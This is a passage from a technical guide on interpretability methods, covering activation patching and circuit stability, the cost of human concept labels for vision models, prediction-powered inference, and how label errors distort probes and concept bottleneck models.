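According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The guide recommends trying a range of corrupted prompts, since each provides different information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the method of corrupting the prompt can change the conclusion. Some corruptions seem to push the model into states it wouldn't normally reach.

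If every pair in the sample has the form "The [noun] on the table", the result applies only to sentences of that form, however many pairs there are.

Pairs on which the model's output barely changes can also produce extreme scores, because the formula divides by that change. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher used a similar ratio, with 0 as the best possible score, and saw scores as high as 20 for single sentences. They concluded that such scores mostly come from small denominators and don't show that the explanation has failed. Averaging the numerator and denominator over all pairs before dividing can reduce the problem.

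### How much circuits change

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections meant to explain how a model does a task. The components are usually attention heads and the processing blocks between them, though researchers also use SAE features. To find a circuit, researchers score every connection (or *edge*) on each pair, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. Scoring them exactly takes two runs per edge for each pair, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 pairs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores for a pair from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs.

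Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits depend on the sample. On GPT-2 small, the exact score of an edge typically had a standard deviation across pairs of about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Suppose two edges have average scores that differ by 10% and vary independently. To reduce the margin of error to the size of that gap, a researcher needs about 190 pairs if the standard deviation is half the average, and about 770 if it equals the average.

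They then applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, on three tasks: verb agreement, naming the right person in a story, and choosing a later year. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The right-hand column below averages only the five combinations of model and task with reported results for all three tests, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences.

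| What changed between circuits | Average overlap, all results | Average overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs resampled by bootstrap (100 times) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72. Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it did. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original pairs, which may explain part of this. But on the story task, the circuits from one Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and only 15% with new datasets. This suggests the two tests also differed in some way other than the resampling.

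Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement met this threshold, and its circuits were identical every time.

Changing the method's settings often had a larger effect. On one Llama model, the circuits from seven versions of the analysis were compared with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.086 for the year task, where the two circuits shared three of 35 edges, and 0.071 for the story task, where they shared one of 14. The story circuits also explained the model poorly, disagreeing with the full model on about 70% of inputs or more.

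Better scoring can reduce some of this variation. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 pairs from about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP. CEAP tracks more closely how each activation changes between the two inputs in a pair. Across the samples, its circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) has a useful design for comparing methods. It gives four methods the same 100 prompts, repeats this with 30 random seeds, and tests the circuits on separate prompts. Differences between the methods then can't come from one of them having easier prompts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) adds that an edge's score may be mostly noise if it keeps switching between positive and negative.

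### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

CEAP did not solve the problem of phrasing. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the template in the other tasks too, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

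This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single sentences. If half of a dataset activates one circuit and half another, the average can be stable without describing either half.

Low overlap between circuits, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. When Makou and colleagues trained small models on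 a task that required two mechanisms, their tests detected the difference.

Wu and colleagues varied the template and Makou and colleagues varied only the words, so both may be right. To find out which finding applies, a researcher has to run each circuit on the other condition's inputs. Makou and colleagues warn that this test should keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of the selected components, a practice that raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

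For image models, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes to the sample. Their method deletes each image with probability p, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs. With high confidence, those components would remain after any r additions, removals or replacements of images, where

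r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. If the auditor started with her 190 needle-billed photographs, each run would use about 19 of them. Anani and colleagues report that the circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than circuits from the standard method, and used up to 41% fewer neurons. But an r of 5 covers only five edits, which is a small change compared with drawing a new sample. To cover changes to 95 of her photographs, she would have to delete more than 99% of them in each run, leaving one or two.

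### What people still have to do

Patching shows that a component affects the output, but not what the component represents. Suppose the auditor pairs a photograph of a hummingbird with one of a sparrow and finds that patching one attention head restores the answer "hummingbird". The head could represent the shape of the bill, the colour of the throat or the blurred wings. To connect it with the bill, she needs pairs that differ only in the bill, such as a photograph and an edited copy with a shorter bill. Software can make the edits, but a person has to check that they left no smear and changed nothing else.

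| Method | What people supply | Error that grows when they supply less |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels for training and testing | Sampling error in the accuracy or direction |
| LIME or Shapley values | Marked bills on a range of photographs | Error in going from a few photographs to the whole class |
| Activation patching and circuits | Valid pairs, names for components | Failure on other phrasings or kinds of image, and wrong names |

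The error in the last row is easy to miss because templates can generate many pairs with little effort. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs from ten templates, and an edge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 within a template (an invented figure). The edge's average score is then only as precise as an average over about 33 independent pairs. With 100 templates and ten pairs from each, it would be as precise as an average over about 270. A language model can write the extra templates, but someone still has to check that they all pose the same task.

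## What it costs to label concepts for large vision models

A computer can patch activations or hide superpixels thousands of times overnight, but a person has to look at every photograph that gets a human label. As calculated earlier, the auditor needs, for example, 139 positive examples to measure a recall of 90% to within five points. To budget for them, she has to know how many photographs somebody must inspect to find them, and what each inspection costs.

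### A formula for the cost

Suppose annotators look at randomly drawn photographs until they have found P positives for each of K concepts. If each concept has a base rate of π, they inspect P/π photographs per concept on average. Let r be the number of people who judge each photograph, t the seconds per judgement and w the hourly wage. Then

cost = K × (P/π) × r × (t/3600) × w

CUB's original labels mark 289 of 11,788 photographs as needle-billed, so finding 100 positives by random inspection takes about 4,080 photographs. If we assume that three people judge each photograph, at five seconds per judgement and $15 an hour, the search takes 17 hours of work and costs $255. With the corrected count of 190 positives, the search takes about 6,200 photographs and 26 hours, and costs $390.

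These are averages, so some searches will take longer. In a large collection with CUB's original base rate, the auditor would need about 4,800 photographs to have a 95% chance of finding 100 positives.

The base rate usually affects the cost more than any other term in the formula because it varies so much. On the same assumptions, 100 positives cost $12.50 if half of the photographs show the concept and $6,250 if one in 1,000 does. When concepts have different base rates, K/π becomes the sum of 1/π over the concepts, and the rarest concepts dominate the sum. If nine concepts have a base rate of 10% and one has a base rate of 0.1%, the rare one accounts for 92% of the judgements.

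Labelling every photograph in CUB for every attribute takes about 3.7 million labels, since the dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes. At five seconds per label, with one person per label, this would take 5,100 hours and cost $76,600. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, sorted the attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour with its 15 options, and asked one question per group. Somebody who picks "needle" from a list of bill shapes has also answered "no" for the other shapes. This reduces the 3.7 million judgements to about 330,000 questions per round of annotation. Even at ten seconds per question, one round would cost about $13,800.

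### Recorded times and pay

Patterson and Hays (2016), in *COCO Attributes*, published their costs in unusual detail. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label people, animals, vehicles and food in everyday photographs. For 20,112 objects, the workers checked all 196 attributes on a list. One task covered about 196 judgements and cost $0.12, of which the worker received $0.10. Three workers did each task, so the total was

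20,112 × 196 / 196 × $0.12 × 3 ≈ $7,240

That is about 0.06 cents per judgement. The price was this low partly because workers ticked only the attributes they saw, on average 9.35 of the 196 per object, and partly because pay was low. A worker would have had to finish a task in 24 seconds to earn $15 an hour, and one who took three minutes earned $2. In the 2025 crowd study of neuron descriptions, Oikarinen and colleagues spent $0.72 on 180 ratings, or 0.4 cents each, which buys about one second of work at $15 an hour. The auditor should therefore budget from measured times and a wage she is willing to pay, and treat published prices per label with caution.

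Unfamiliar concepts take much longer to label. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase. Carion and colleagues timed people doing this by hand for specialised foods and drinks. An image took 236 seconds on average when it contained the item and 71 seconds when it didn't. The 71 seconds is closer to the time for a yes-or-no label, because there was nothing to outline. Carion and colleagues attribute even that much time to the research annotators had to do to understand each phrase.

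An annotator who judges the same concept on a thousand photographs has to look it up only once. Five seconds per photograph may therefore be realistic for needle-shaped bills if the auditor gives each annotator a single concept and a page of examples. Timing a pilot of 100 photographs would show whether it is.

Medical concepts often need specialists to label them. If a radiologist earned $150 an hour and took 30 seconds per image (both figures are again assumptions), searching through 6,200 images would cost about $7,750 with one opinion per image and $23,000 with three.

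### How researchers made the main concept datasets

Many researchers avoid these costs by reusing existing labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the Broden dataset by merging five datasets whose images already had labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials or textures. They combined synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. They added colour labels with software that gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

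| Category in Broden | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

Wenkmann and Garreau give an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, but this matches only the scenes. Without the colours, the figures above average about 410 examples per concept, and a few common concepts account for much of that. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) required at least 1,000 examples per concept, which left only around 200 of nearly 1,200 concepts. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a later version of the dataset, Broden+, merged similar concepts and removed sparse ones, leaving 1,002 concepts with at least 20 examples each.

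Reused labels also need checking. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used a version of Broden made up of image crops, and gave random samples to illustrate that many of its labels were unreliable.

CUB required more new labour. Wah and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, had several workers filter each one, and took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The part locations probably took more work than the attributes. Five workers marked each of 15 parts, such as the beak and the tail, in every photograph, for a total of about 884,000 judgements.

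The third dataset, ImageNet Object Attributes, adds labels for colours, shapes, patterns and textures to a subset of ImageNet. It is the source of "furry", "striped" and the other everyday concepts that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues probed in their vision transformer. None of the three datasets would help an auditor whose concept it does not label. In the experience of de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, labelled data is generally the main cost of probing.

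Labelling classes instead of photographs can take far fewer judgements. For traffic signs, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a formal description of each of the 43 sign types. A stop sign, for example, is octagonal and red with a white symbol, and those labels apply to every photograph of one. For CUB, describing 200 species by 312 attributes would take 62,400 judgements, about a sixtieth of the 3.7 million needed to label each photograph.

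This works less well for birds than for signs. A photograph of a hummingbird facing the camera would inherit the label "needle-shaped bill" even if the bill weren't visible. The label would also depend on the species alone, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising species.

### Models trained on concept labels

A probe needs labels for a sample of photographs, but a *concept bottleneck model* in its standard form needs them across its whole training set. It first predicts a list of concepts from a photograph and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If gₖ(x) is its prediction for concept k and f turns all the concept predictions into a species, training minimises the average of

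error of f(g(x)) + λ × (error of g₁(x) + error of g₂(x) + …)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The second term needs a label for every concept on every photograph. In return, a user can see which concepts led to a prediction. If the model overlooks a needle-shaped bill, the user can correct that one value and see whether the predicted species changes.

Training on 6,000 photographs with 100 concepts takes 600,000 labels. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, so labelling 100 concepts in each would take 120 million labels. At two seconds per label and $15 an hour, that would cost about $1 million with only one annotator per label.

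Several versions of the concept bottleneck model need fewer labels. The simplest omits the concept term from the training loss for photographs without concept labels. A *post-hoc* version starts from a finished model, uses a separate labelled set such as Broden to find a direction for each concept, and fits only the last step from concepts to classes. With 250 labelled photographs for each of 100 concepts, this takes 25,000 labels instead of 600,000. A *label-free* version uses a language model to list plausible concepts for each class and an image-text model such as CLIP to score every photograph for them.

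The label-free version still needs human labels, but at a later stage. CLIP might give any photograph of a hummingbird a high score for "needle-shaped bill", and the bottleneck would then contain a species detector with a misleading name. To check for this, somebody has to label a test set for each concept. The auditor also has to explain a finished model. A new bottleneck model would be easier to interpret, but building one wouldn't reveal what the existing model represents.

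Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, works with the finished model and avoids concept labels in another way. His method, TextCAVs, uses images and texts to train linear maps between the model's activations and CLIP's. He then passes a phrase through CLIP's text encoder and one of the maps to get a direction in the model's own activation space. The rest of the calculation is the same as in TCAV. Nicolson used the method to debug a classifier of chest X-rays, a field where expert labels are expensive. A TextCAV would replace the photographs the auditor uses to fit the direction, but she would still need labelled photographs to test whether the direction tracks the shape of the bill.

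### What grows with the size of the model

A model's width alone doesn't raise the number of labels needed per concept, and Wu and Wei found that larger language models needed fewer. But larger models have wider activations, which can mean more features to check. If an SAE has 64 features per activation dimension, it has 49,152 features per layer at width 768 and 393,216 at width 6,144. At $0.72 per description, checking every feature of one layer would cost about $35,000 for the narrower model and $283,000 for the wider one. If the wider model has 48 layers, checking all of them would cost $13.6 million.

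The full price applies only when a researcher wants a verified description of every feature, which few claims require. To report what share of the descriptions are accurate, she can check a random sample. About 385 features give a margin of error of five percentage points, whether the SAE has 50,000 features or 400,000, and checking them at the same price costs less than $300. If she relies on one feature, she only has to check that one.

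A model trained on varied images can recognise more concepts, so the list of concepts that people might ask about also grows. Carion and colleagues used a catalogue of 22.4 million entries to find new concepts for SAM 3, and 52,400 of them are under birds. If each bird entry needed a $390 search, the total would exceed $20 million. An audit of a large model therefore has to start from a short list of concepts that matter to its purpose.

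### Searching where positives are likely

The quickest way to reduce the labelling work for a rare concept is to have an image-text model rank the photographs by how well they match a description, such as "a bird with a needle-shaped bill", so that annotators can start with the best matches. If one in three of the highest-ranked photographs shows the concept, annotators need to check 300 photographs to find 100 positives, instead of 6,200 with a random search.

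Carion and colleagues combined two kinds of search. One compares the text of a concept with every image. The other averages the activations of reference photographs and looks for similar images. The second may work better for a term that the text model represents poorly, because a few examples from a field guide can replace the name.

The measured saving from a search model depends on the task. Oikarinen and colleagues got a 30-fold saving from SigLIP with weighted sampling, which corrects for the unequal chances of selection. A simple ranking doesn't allow that correction.

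Without that correction, positives from the top of a ranking are suitable for training a probe but risky for testing it. They tend to be clear, typical examples, so a probe will find a larger share of them than of all the needle-shaped bills in the collection. The risk is greatest if the auditor ranks photographs by the bird model's own activations, because she would then find the bills that the model represents well and miss the others. The rejected photographs near the top are also useful, because many show thin bills that a probe might confuse with needle-shaped ones.

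### Choosing the next question

In *active selection*, the auditor uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next. Usually, she trains a probe on a small labelled set, asks people to label the photographs closest to the probe's boundary, and retrains the probe with the new labels. For a rare concept, she might first ask about the highest-scoring photographs to collect enough positives.

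Patterson and Hays measured the savings from a variant that selects questions instead of photographs. They started with the 20,112 fully labelled objects. For each new object, their algorithm follows these steps:

1. Find the labelled objects of the same type that match all the answers so far.
2. Ask workers about the attribute that is most common among those objects and that nobody has asked about yet.
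3. Add the answer and repeat. If fewer than five matching objects remain, use the 100 objects with the most similar answers.

In a simulation with 1,000 objects, Patterson and Hays found 80% of the objects' attributes with about 20 questions per object, although the full list has 196 attributes. They then used this method to label 24,492 new objects for $2,469. Asking about every attribute would have cost $8,817.

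Asking about roughly a tenth of the attributes saved 72% rather than about 90%, because each new task covered fewer judgements, which made each judgement 2.7 times as expensive. The algorithm also depended on the first $7,240 of complete labels. Including those, labelling all 44,604 objects cost about $9,700 instead of $16,100, a saving of 40%. The percentage saved would rise as more objects were added.

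The method tends to miss rare attributes, and Patterson and Hays treated any attribute they hadn't asked about as absent when they trained classifiers, so an auditor studying a rare concept could lose many of her positive examples. Patterson and Hays chose not to let a visual classifier select the images because it might miss the most unusual-looking examples. With either approach, the test set should come from a separate random or weighted sample, since actively selected photographs no longer represent the collection.

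### Letting models label and people correct

SAM 3's training data came from an annotation pipeline that used models at nearly every step. For each image, one model proposed phrases and another proposed outlines for the matching objects. The next two steps checked whether each outline was good and whether any object was missing. People then corrected the images that failed the second check.

At first, people did all the checking. Carion and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3.2, which takes both images and text as input, on those human answers and used it for most of the checks. They measured how much human time this saved when labelling foods and drinks that neither SAM 3 nor the checking models had been trained on. The table gives the average number of seconds per image-phrase pair.

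| Procedure | Item present | Item absent | Typical mix (88.5% absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outline everything by hand | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from proposed outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check and correct in separate steps | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models check, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The full pipeline reduced human time by about three-quarters. People achieved more than half of that saving when they did all the checks themselves in separate steps, so a team without a checking model can also save time by dividing the work this way. About 86% of the total saving came from images that didn't contain the item, which should help with rare concepts, where annotators spend nearly all their time looking at negatives. For videos, however, annotators took about 40% longer when they started from machine proposals than when they worked by hand, though they also found 9% more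 objects.

The savings do not include the human labelling used to train the checking models. The first phase alone produced 4.3 million human-checked pairs of image and phrase. But Carion and colleagues report that the model that checks for missing objects can reach human accuracy in a new domain with a few thousand examples from it, and that the other checking model usually needs none.

Human accuracy is a modest standard here. Carion and colleagues treated the majority answer of several annotators as the truth, then scored one more person and the model against it. On average, the person was right about missing objects 81.8% of the time and the model 81.1%. For the quality of outlines, the person scored 75% and the model 77.7%.

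Machine labels can also be good enough for training. In another test on foods and drinks, the researchers trained SAM 3 on labels checked either by models or by people. The model trained on machine-checked labels performed slightly worse at first but eventually caught up, as long as the training data also included older images with high-quality labels. Without those images, the gap was larger.

The auditor should expect more mistakes for needle-shaped bills than for common objects, because SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised concepts outside its training data, such as types of aircraft. If a model found 90% of the needle-shaped bills in CUB and wrongly marked 5% of the other photographs, it would mark 171 photographs correctly and about 580 incorrectly.

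Such labels make a good shortlist for annotators, though they would make a bad training set. Annotators would check about 750 photographs instead of 11,788. With three judgements of five seconds per photograph, the cost falls from about $740 to $47, but the shortlist misses 19 of the 190 positives. Before relying on a shortlist, the auditor has to estimate how many positives the model misses, which requires labels for photographs outside it.

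### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need correct labels for individual photographs, only an average over a collection, such as a base rate or a probe's accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many machine labels with a few human ones to estimate such an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure the machine's average error and then subtract it:

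estimate = (average of the machine labels on N photographs) − (average of machine label minus human label on n photographs)

The n photographs have to be a random sample from the same population as the N, and the labelling model must not have learnt from them. The estimate is then correct on average, however biased the model is. Its 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s²_error/n + s²_machine/N)

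where s²_error is the variance of the difference between machine and human label, and s²_machine is the variance of the machine labels. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on the first term.

In an invented example, a camera at a hummingbird feeder has taken 100,000 photographs, and an auditor wants to know how many show a needle-shaped bill. A model marks 34% of them. She labels another 500 photographs at random and finds that the model wrongly marked 30 and missed 10, so it overestimates by 20/500, or four percentage points. Her corrected estimate is 30%, with a margin of ±2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of ±4.0 points, and she would need about 1,320 of them to match the smaller margin. If she had used the model's labels without correction, she would have reported 34% with a margin of ±0.3 points, an estimate that is too high despite its narrow margin.

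Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to establish a finding with and without machine labels:

| Question | With machine labels | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are more than 20% of galaxies spiral? | 189 | 449 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Do certain protein changes favour disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Does typical gene expression exceed a set level? | 764 | 900 |

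The savings range from 15% for gene expression to 60% for proteins. In every application tested, an interval based on uncorrected machine labels missed the true value.

When the concept is rare, the method can increase the number of human labels needed. At CUB's corrected base rate of 1.6%, almost all human labels are "no", so they vary little. If a model finds 90% of the positives and wrongly marks 2% of the negatives as positive, the differences between its labels and the human ones vary more than the human labels do. The auditor would then need about 32% more human labels than if she had ignored the model.

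A small change solves this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version with a weight λ, which multiplies the machine labels in both parts of the estimate. With λ = 0 the method ignores the model, and with λ = 1 it is the original formula. When N is very large, the best choice is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. The number of human labels needed is then

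(1 − ρ²) × the number needed without the model

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. In the rare example, ρ² is about 0.37 and the best λ about 0.42, so the model now saves 37% of the labels. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

The auditor can use the same formula for a probe's accuracy. The human label shows whether the probe was right about a photograph, and the machine label provides a guess. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, she needs about 625 test labels instead of 1,225 to measure an accuracy of 85% to within two points. The method doesn't produce more positives for training, and it can't identify which machine labels are wrong.

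If no suitable labelling model exists, a researcher may have to train one on her own human labels. She could train on some and use the rest to correct for the model's errors, but both sets would then be small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every label for both purposes by rotating which labels train the model and which correct for its errors, as in cross-validation. This consistently gave more statistical power than a fixed split.

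Cheap labels can also come from people. In a medical audit, crowd workers could label every image and a radiologist could label a random sample. If the crowd made as many mistakes as the model at the hummingbird feeder, 500 expert labels combined with the crowd's labels would give the same margin as 1,320 expert labels alone. At $1.25 per expert label, the price in the earlier example, 500 labels cost $625 and 1,320 cost $1,650, so the crowd would be worth hiring only if it charged less than the difference of about $1,000.

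## Errors that more labels do not remove

The auditor's intervals and label counts assume that her labels are right and that her photographs are a fair sample of the ones she cares about. If either assumption fails, her estimate has a *systematic error*, which means that it settles on the wrong value as the sample grows. With b as the systematic error and s²/n as the variance from sampling,

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

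Suppose a probe is 85% accurate, but a fault in the test labels makes it score 82% on average. The systematic error is three percentage points, and the errors in points are:

| Test labels | Sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The two parts of the error are equal at n = s²/b², here about 164 labels. At ten times that number, even unlimited further labels would reduce the total error by less than 5%. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval has a margin of 0.8 points but almost certainly misses the true accuracy.

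A learning curve doesn't reveal this kind of error. If the auditor's curve levels off at 94%, the layer may lack some information about the bill, or 6% of her test labels may be wrong.

### Wrong labels

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues inverted randomly chosen training labels to measure the effect on probe accuracy. With 20% of the labels inverted, accuracy fell by 9.3% in relative terms, which would take a probe from 90% to about 82%. Accuracy fell much faster when more than 30% were inverted.

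Let P be the chance that a photograph with given activations shows the concept. If each label is flipped with probability q, the chance that the label is "yes" becomes

q + (1 − 2q)P

If each label is flipped at random with probability q, below 50%, an example whose correct label is positive with probability P is labelled positive with probability q + (1 − 2q)P. This equals 50% exactly when P does, so the ideal boundary stays where it was. But the signal is weaker, and a probe needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels to place the boundary equally well. That is about 3 times as many at 20% noise, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. More labels can therefore make up for random errors in the training set.

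CUB's original labels have errors of a different kind. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled images for 11 attributes and found that an average of 18.2% of the original labels were wrong. Of these errors, 93.4% marked an absent concept as present. The samples were roughly balanced, so these rates don't apply to CUB as a whole. The published counts add up to an error rate of about 34% for positive labels and 3% for negative labels. Of 500 photographs labelled as showing a white crown, 259 did not show one.

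Training on the original labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%, more than the 9.3% lost to random flips at a slightly higher rate. The comparison is imperfect because the 9.3% is an average over all the models, while the 13.1% comes from CUB alone. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also tested these probes on the original labels, so wrong test labels may account for part of the loss.

One-sided errors can do more harm because they move the boundary. Suppose half of the photographs show a concept and annotators wrongly label 36% of the others "yes", so that 18% of all labels are wrong. A photograph with probability P of showing the concept then has a P + 0.36(1 − P) chance of a "yes" label. The boundary falls where that chance is 50%, which is now at P = 22% instead of P = 50%. In the earlier example of two round clouds, this would raise the false alarm rate from 6% to 13%. More labels would make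 the estimate of the boundary more precise but would not move it back.

The auditor could undo that shift by balancing her training set using the faulty labels, but only if the wrong positives were a random selection of the negatives. Errors are more harmful when the mislabelled photographs look alike. Suppose all 99 wrong positives for "needle-shaped bill" were hummingbirds with hidden bills, and every correct positive was a hummingbird too. A probe that detected hummingbirds would agree with all 289 positive labels, while a perfect probe for visible bills would disagree with 99 of them. Training would favour the hummingbird detector, and more so with more photographs labelled the same way.

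Annotators can also miss concepts that are present. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), online workers marked which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph. With a list of eight concepts, they marked 72% of those present, compared with 57% for a list of 32. Long lists cost less per label but may leave many positives unmarked.

### Wrong test labels and how to check them

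Errors in the test labels limit the score itself. If a probe has accuracy a and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy averages

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With random errors in 18.2% of the labels, a probe that is 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.818 + 0.05 × 0.182, or about 79%. A perfect probe scores 82%. If the auditor knew the label error rate e, she could solve for the probe's true accuracy a, but only if the label errors are unrelated to the probe's mistakes. In the hummingbird example they are closely related, and the wrong probe gets a perfect score.

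Label errors also affect comparisons between probes. If 18.2% of labels are wrong at random, a three-point gap between two probes shrinks to 1.9 points. If the probes disagree on 10% of photographs, the number of test photographs needed to detect the gap rises from 870 to about 2,150. With one-sided errors, the worse probe may score higher, and a larger test set would make that result look more certain.

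Before buying more labels, the auditor should recheck some of the ones she has, starting with the test set. She should sample separately from the examples labelled positive and those labelled negative. If 34 out of 100 positive labels are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate among positive labels is 25% to 44%. At five seconds each, one person could recheck all 289 labels in under half an hour.

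The person rechecking should not see the old labels and needs a written rule for doubtful cases. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues counted an attribute only if it was visible in the photograph, even when the species was known to have it. Some of the 99 "errors" may therefore reflect a different rule used by the original annotators. More labels can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on the auditor's question.

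### Wrong labels in concept bottleneck models

Label errors can do far more damage when a model must base its answer on the labelled concepts. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped CUB's concept labels and trained bottleneck models on the altered labels.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
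| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average. With 20% of labels flipped, this group averaged 66.5% accuracy, against 99.0% for the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn. When a concept is rare, random flips produce mostly false positives. For example, if its base rate is 10%, flipping 20% of all labels leaves only 31% of the "yes" labels correct.

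Correcting the concepts after training did not fully repair models trained on noisy labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its correct value, the model trained on unflipped labels identified 99.8% of species correctly, but the model trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%. The noisy model's last step, which predicts species from concepts, had also learnt from bad predictions.

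Better training methods recover some of the lost accuracy. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without making the model much worse. With 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, recovering 3.8 of the 24 points lost. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training loss was more robust than the standard one when 10% to 40% of labels were flipped. Both studies flipped labels at random, so their results may not apply to one-sided errors like CUB's.

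### Photographs from another source

Correct labels can still give a misleading explanation if the photographs come from an unsuitable source. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier, a ResNet18, with ADE20k and Pascal, two labelled datasets that are part of Broden.

When logistic regression was used to predict the classifier's output from labelled concepts, the main concepts for "hockey arena" depended on the dataset. They were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different descriptions with the two datasets. For example, it described one as a "pool table" neuron with ADE20k and a "horse" neuron with Pascal.

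Concept directions also differed. For 32 concepts, the cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal directions averaged less than 0.1, although the probes' AUROC averaged 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

A low cosine can also come from sampling error. To separate the causes, the auditor can draw two samples from each dataset, all of the same size, and compute

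similarity without sampling error ≈ (cosine between datasets) / √(cosine within A × cosine within B)

Suppose that directions estimated from two samples of the same bird collection have a cosine of 0.67, both for CUB and for a second collection, while directions from different collections have a cosine of 0.40 (invented figures). Correcting for sampling noise gives a similarity of 0.40/0.67, or about 0.60, so the two collections would give directions about 53° apart even with unlimited labels.

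The exact figures from 2023 come from one small classifier, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in a single setting, but later work supports the general concern. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained concept directions for a skin cancer classifier with 70 images per concept. For medical concepts such as irregular streaks, probes were 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. A probe learns to separate the concept images from the negatives, so changing the negatives changes what the direction means as well as the probe's accuracy.

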